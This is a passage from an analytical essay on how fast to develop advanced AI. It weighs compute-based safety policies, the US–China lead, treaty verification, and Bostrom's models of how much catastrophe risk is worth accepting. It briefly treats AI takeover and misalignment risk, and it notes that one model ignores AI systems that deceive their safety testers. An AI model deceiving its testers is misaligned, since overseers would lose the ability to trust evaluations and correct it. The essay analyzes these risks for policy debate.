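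Gan proposes that companies first spend 12 months putting all their compute into safety research and none into capability. Compute quadruples meanwhile, so they can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of their compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. If it is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive, Gan does not know whether some other policy could succeed.

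At a productivity of 0.69, learning first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe during takeoff, compared with 75% at full speed. But customers get no AI services for 30 months. Gan estimates that they lose 13% of the value of five years of services. The loss is that small mainly because compute grows so fast that most of the value comes in the later years. No company whose investors expect revenue next quarter would choose a 30-month delay. If productivity is as high as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

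The policy also relies on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of those lessons become useless as capabilities grow, learning first requires safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Gan's figure for productivity is a guess, derived from the AI Futures Project's view that a good system of risk limits could reduce a 75% risk to 40%.

Even if a government knew the productivity, it would still need to measure the danger to enforce a limit. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models of July 2026, let alone tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one. The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best kind of rule in principle, because it would reward companies for safer designs as well as for going slowly. But Lifland argues it is not the right approach now. Auditors can count chips much more easily than estimate the chance of a takeover,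 and companies would press them for a low estimate.

### Is a national slowdown enough?

Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks an American slowdown would probably be enough, although Amodei does not say so and supports coordination with China. Lifland disagrees because he thinks the slowdown would need to last many years, and that the United States would lose its lead as a result.

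Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. His disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about how long alignment will take. Most of the work could fit within the American lead if two years are enough, but not if ten are necessary.

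The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers use American algorithms and train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy. By these estimates, the United States could adopt the 60- to 90-day waiting period and stay ahead, while the 15% cap would use up about all the time it has before China catches up.

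Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that months are the wrong measure of the US lead over China. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States could therefore use some of its lead to work on safety, then keep level with China using only part of its chips.

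Pacing might delay development less than it seems. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period would add a delay of about four weeks. If a steadier pace prevented one or two such setbacks, it might save as much time as it used.

The argument from compute has weak points, some of which Parrack considers. China could pool its chips in a single project while American companies remained divided, or it could get around the export controls that keep its share small. Letting China catch up could also be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a leader takes the largest risks when its rival is close, which is when the faster research that Parrack counts on would be most tempting. And although a compute advantage makes it easier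 for the United States to slow down, it doesn't make China do the same.

A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the models behind it. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both think American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined government. If China could copy a new model within days, racing ahead would improve both countries' AI at nearly the same time. Slowing down while improving security might lengthen the lead, so Anthropic's 18,000 repairs are relevant to the competition with China as well as to safety.

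An international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland names two possible models. Plan A, the project's own proposal, would slow development in every country and make all AI research public. Under Plan S, a stricter treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban research that leads toward superintelligence, and track AI chips to check that everyone complies. An agreement could create an overhang of unused compute, so the AI Futures Project suggests "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

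Compute is the most promising thing to verify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it, for example in operations per second, and that only a few companies own enough of it to matter. Within one country, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors with good access to the companies would be enough. Verification between governments would require more, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips, because a state could tamper with equipment or hide whole data centers. A strategy from the research institute RAND, which Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States work now on technology for checking possible agreements, before it knows whether it will want one.

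Export controls complicate any such deal. The United Nations paper notes that they already make compute a contentious subject, and Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it seeks China's cooperation. China would have to let inspectors count chips that the United States is trying to stop it from buying. That might still be in China's interest if it feared losing control of AI, but the controls give Chinese officials a reason to see pacing as a way to keep their country behind.

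Politics did not favor a slowdown in the autumn of 2026. President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the two governments took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that Trump had turned down wider cooperation. At home he preferred the voluntary White House Accord, whose terms Basu summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

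These positions could change quickly after a serious accident, and the disruption from an agreement would then depend on how governments had prepared. If inspectors could already monitor chips and data centers, companies might stop training stronger models but keep serving customers. If not, the AI Futures Project warns, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

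## How much risk is worth taking to get the benefits sooner?

A person can accept that faster AI development makes a catastrophe more likely and still favor going faster. About 62 million people die each year, most of them from disease or old age. If an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging, each year of delay would deprive tens of millions of people of the chance to live much longer. People who agree about the danger may still disagree about how much risk that chance is worth.

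*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the most detailed case for developing superintelligence quickly. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them at once, when the disease will kill them before long anyway. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people will still die if they refuse superintelligence, whereas refusing to play roulette keeps them safe.

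### The break-even risk

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which in his paper means counting only what happens to people alive today. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill eight billion people, not because it would prevent later generations from existing.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. They would then live roughly 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. The break-even probability is

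1 − (years left without superintelligence ÷ years left with it)

which gives 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life would also be twice as good, the figure rises to 98.6%.

The break-even risk depends on how much medicine improves. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life. It also depends on age, as the table shows for two other people.

| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if it gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if it adds 20 years |
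|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 66.7% |
| 40 (Bostrom's average) | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 70 | 95.0% | 22.2% |

Old people have less to lose and can't wait as long, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch, as should people who are ill or poor. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore mean launching sooner. In response to doubts that old people want more life, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

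Bostrom's calculation shows only that life expectancy would be higher than if superintelligence were never built. He does not recommend taking a 97% risk, and he explained in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If that share is 10%, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year and to 16.2% after two. While they wait, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years.

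At a risk of 20%, a year's wait lowers the danger from AI by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so the wait also costs about two points. It is best to launch at about this level, or more exactly when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it and r is the speed of safety progress. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this comes to 19%. If it removes 50%, the figure is 3.4%. If it removes only 1%, the figure is 69%, because waiting achieves so little. A higher starting risk means a longer wait to reach the launch level, but it doesn't change that level.

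Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one at a time. First, he discounts future years of life by 3% per year. Then he assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good. Finally, he assumes that additional years are worth less as lives get longer. The table shows the best delay after each step.

| Starting risk and share removed each year | Years of life only | Future discounted | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less | Risk at launch in the last case |
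|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10% a year | none | none | none | none | 5% |
| 20%, 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 50%, 1% a year | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 50%, 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50%, 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4% |
| 80%, 10% a year | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

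Discounting future benefits favors waiting, because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead while the danger is immediate. The prospect of a better life favors moving sooner, because people want that life to begin soon. How long to wait also depends on the initial risk that AI kills everyone. If safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year, someone who accepts the researchers' median estimates of 5% to 10% would not wait at all. Someone who starts from 50% would wait years, until the risk had fallen to about 20%, and then go ahead.

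All these delays are probably too short, because the model overstates how many people will die in the near future. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan, but most people alive today will die decades from now. About 62 million people actually die each year, which is about 0.8% of the world's population and a third of the model's rate. Putting 0.8% into Bostrom's formula, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, lengthens the best delay from eight months to almost 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. The true best delay would be a little shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Still, with a more realistic death rate, the formula favors a long slowdown over hurrying, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

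### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until someone has a system capable of general intelligence, then perhaps pause before running it at full scale or releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers can test the real system instead of its weaker predecessors and can use it to help with their research. He expects progress to slow again after they solve the easier problems.

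In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and then 5% a year. Research therefore removes nearly half of the remaining risk in the first 16 months with the system, but less than a quarter in the five years before it. The best pause is about nine months if the starting risk is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%.

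Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could get the system sooner. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to have the system immediately and pause for the same 16 months. At the model's rates, the risk at launch is then about 26% instead of 20%, because nobody has done the five years of earlier research. In the model, getting the benefits five years sooner outweighs the six extra percentage points of risk.

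This plan assumes that researchers can study the finished system safely. Another version of the model adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. If the system is five years away and early safety progress is 10% a year, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. But the model doesn't account for systems that deceive their testers.

It is also unclear who would pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to work on safety, because the pause would end on its own when a rival caught up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so one company could not pause for 16 months. A longer pause would need a government or an international agreement, and Bostrom fears that either could drive research underground or into the military, or turn into a permanent ban. He also worries that people who saw an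 early pause achieve nothing would refuse a later one.

In *Import AI 445*, Clark mentions the likely criticism that stopping at just the right moment is like catching a falling knife. The race between companies makes stopping even harder. If companies hurry and then fail to pause, the world takes on the extra risk without the research that was supposed to reduce it.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

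In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and came to a very different conclusion, that safety matters far more than speed. He estimated that the stars in our galactic supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time, so each second's delay in settling them loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny part of that time, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, and Bostrom wrote that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce the risk of losing humanity's future by one percentage point.

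This change of view can make the best delay much longer under the launch formula from his newer paper. Suppose the aim is to maximize the chance that humanity has a long future, other dangers add 0.1% risk a year, and an aligned superintelligence would end them. Then 0.1% replaces the yearly death rate in the formula. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay is about 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. If the other dangers added 1% a year, the best delay would be about eight years.

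*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the same two kinds of danger and finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Better safety methods might then fail to make the world safer, because a developer who would have waited at a risk of 40% may launch once the methods reduce it to 15%.

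Bostrom's two papers are consistent. He had already written in 2003 that someone who counts only the lives of actual people should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive today have to survive long enough to enjoy the new technology. The disagreement is about whose lives count. One reader of the 2026 paper defended its approach by arguing that everyone alive today counts for almost nothing next to 10²³ possible people, and that no moral theory with that result should be taken seriously. Others answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

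The evidence on how much people care about future generations is mixed. Governments plan for nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years, but they spend far more on people alive now. A survey by Schubert and colleagues found that people do not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest terms.

Even a little concern for later generations makes the best delay in the model much longer. A reader recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live about 1,008 years, compared with 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's first table grew to at least four years.

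### Money or longer lives?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger economic growth is worth. He imagines that society can turn on a powerful AI, enjoy rapid growth, and later shut it down for good. In the example that Stanford GSB describes, each year with the AI carries a 1% chance of ending the world.

The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra money adds less to well-being as people get richer. Economists often use logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, society should run the AI for 40 years, according to a summary of a talk Jones gave to Markus Academy (2023). People would end up 55 times as rich, but with a one in three chance of extinction.

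Jones finds that much less risk is worth taking if extra money loses its value faster as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2 or more, money cannot raise well-being above a certain ceiling. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, puts that ceiling at 7, in units of a person's current annual consumption. On the same scale, a year of life today is worth 6. Even unlimited wealth would then make life only one-sixth better, which would justify at most a 14% chance of death (1 − 6/7). With the same growth and danger as before, society should stop after about four and a half years, having taken a total risk of about 4%.

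However, Jones finds that even these cautious people should accept large risks if AI greatly reduces the death rate. Better medicine adds years of life, which is also what extinction takes away, so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. Growth alone is therefore a weak reason to risk extinction, and the case for taking a large risk depends mainly on medicine.

Extra years of life might be worth less than earlier ones, though. Bostrom notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that could double the years they have left. He allows for this with a fairly mild adjustment, based on studies of how people value their health. For the choice between 40 years and 1,400, this lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. Someone who thinks a life is complete at about 70 would accept much less risk. Bostrom argues that people find this view attractive because old age now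 brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

### Whose lives are at stake?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that people care about more than their own years of life. He expects hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess is plausible, and 1% is far below the risks in Bostrom's tables. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

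Readers raised similar objections in the comments, saying that many people want their children to have happy lives, want humanity to continue, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favors waiting while concern for aging parents favors speed, and he suggested in his paper that the two roughly cancel out. That argument works for relatives who are already alive, but not for unborn grandchildren. On consent, he replied that it is useful to work out what a patient stands to gain from an operation, whoever makes the final decision.

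The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, while a failed launch would also kill everyone who had refused. Bostrom's side can reply that people who die during a delay did not consent to it either. The two wrongs are equal only if failing to save people is as bad as killing them. One reader argued that anyone who blocks a cure harms the patients who then die. Another compared a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure with a factory whose pollution causes the disease, and said that only the factory does harm. A government that stops AI research falls between the scientist and the factory, since it prevents the cure deliberately but does so to avoid a danger to everyone.

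A reader's thought experiment shows why average life expectancy isn't enough to decide how much risk to take. Suppose someone could give 3% of humanity 1,400 more years each by killing the other 97%. The average would be slightly higher than the 40 years people have left now, but almost everyone would find the bargain monstrous. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be different from letting technology advance, and that many people also object to such unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that his model omits. Anyone who cares about the future should prefer even this bargain to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants.

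The average also doesn't show who would get the treatment. If only a few thousand billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would hardly change, and there would be almost no benefit to set against the risk. Other readers pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could enslave or torture everyone else. Bostrom's calculations treat failure as death, though he notes that misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive and takes this as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of misalignment. But if the survivors would be worse off than the dead, their survival is a reason to tolerate only a lower chance.

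Bostrom says his analysis is incomplete. It leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He writes that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy, and he told readers that he would not defend its person-affecting view as the correct one overall. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom disown conclusions that others will quote as advice. The paper is easy to quote that way, because Bostrom writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting."

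The case for hurrying would be much weaker if medicine could extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. People might then do best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because waiting that long would add no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does at today's death rates. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, and readers criticized him for treating it as a side case when it could change his conclusion so much.

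He replied that longevity research has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to take longer to develop superintelligence. If people could become safe from both early death and the collapse of civilization, he wrote, even someone who counts only people now alive would favor a much slower and more cautious pace. Governments could therefore reduce the harm from delay by using existing AI to work on aging and disease while they hold back more dangerous systems.
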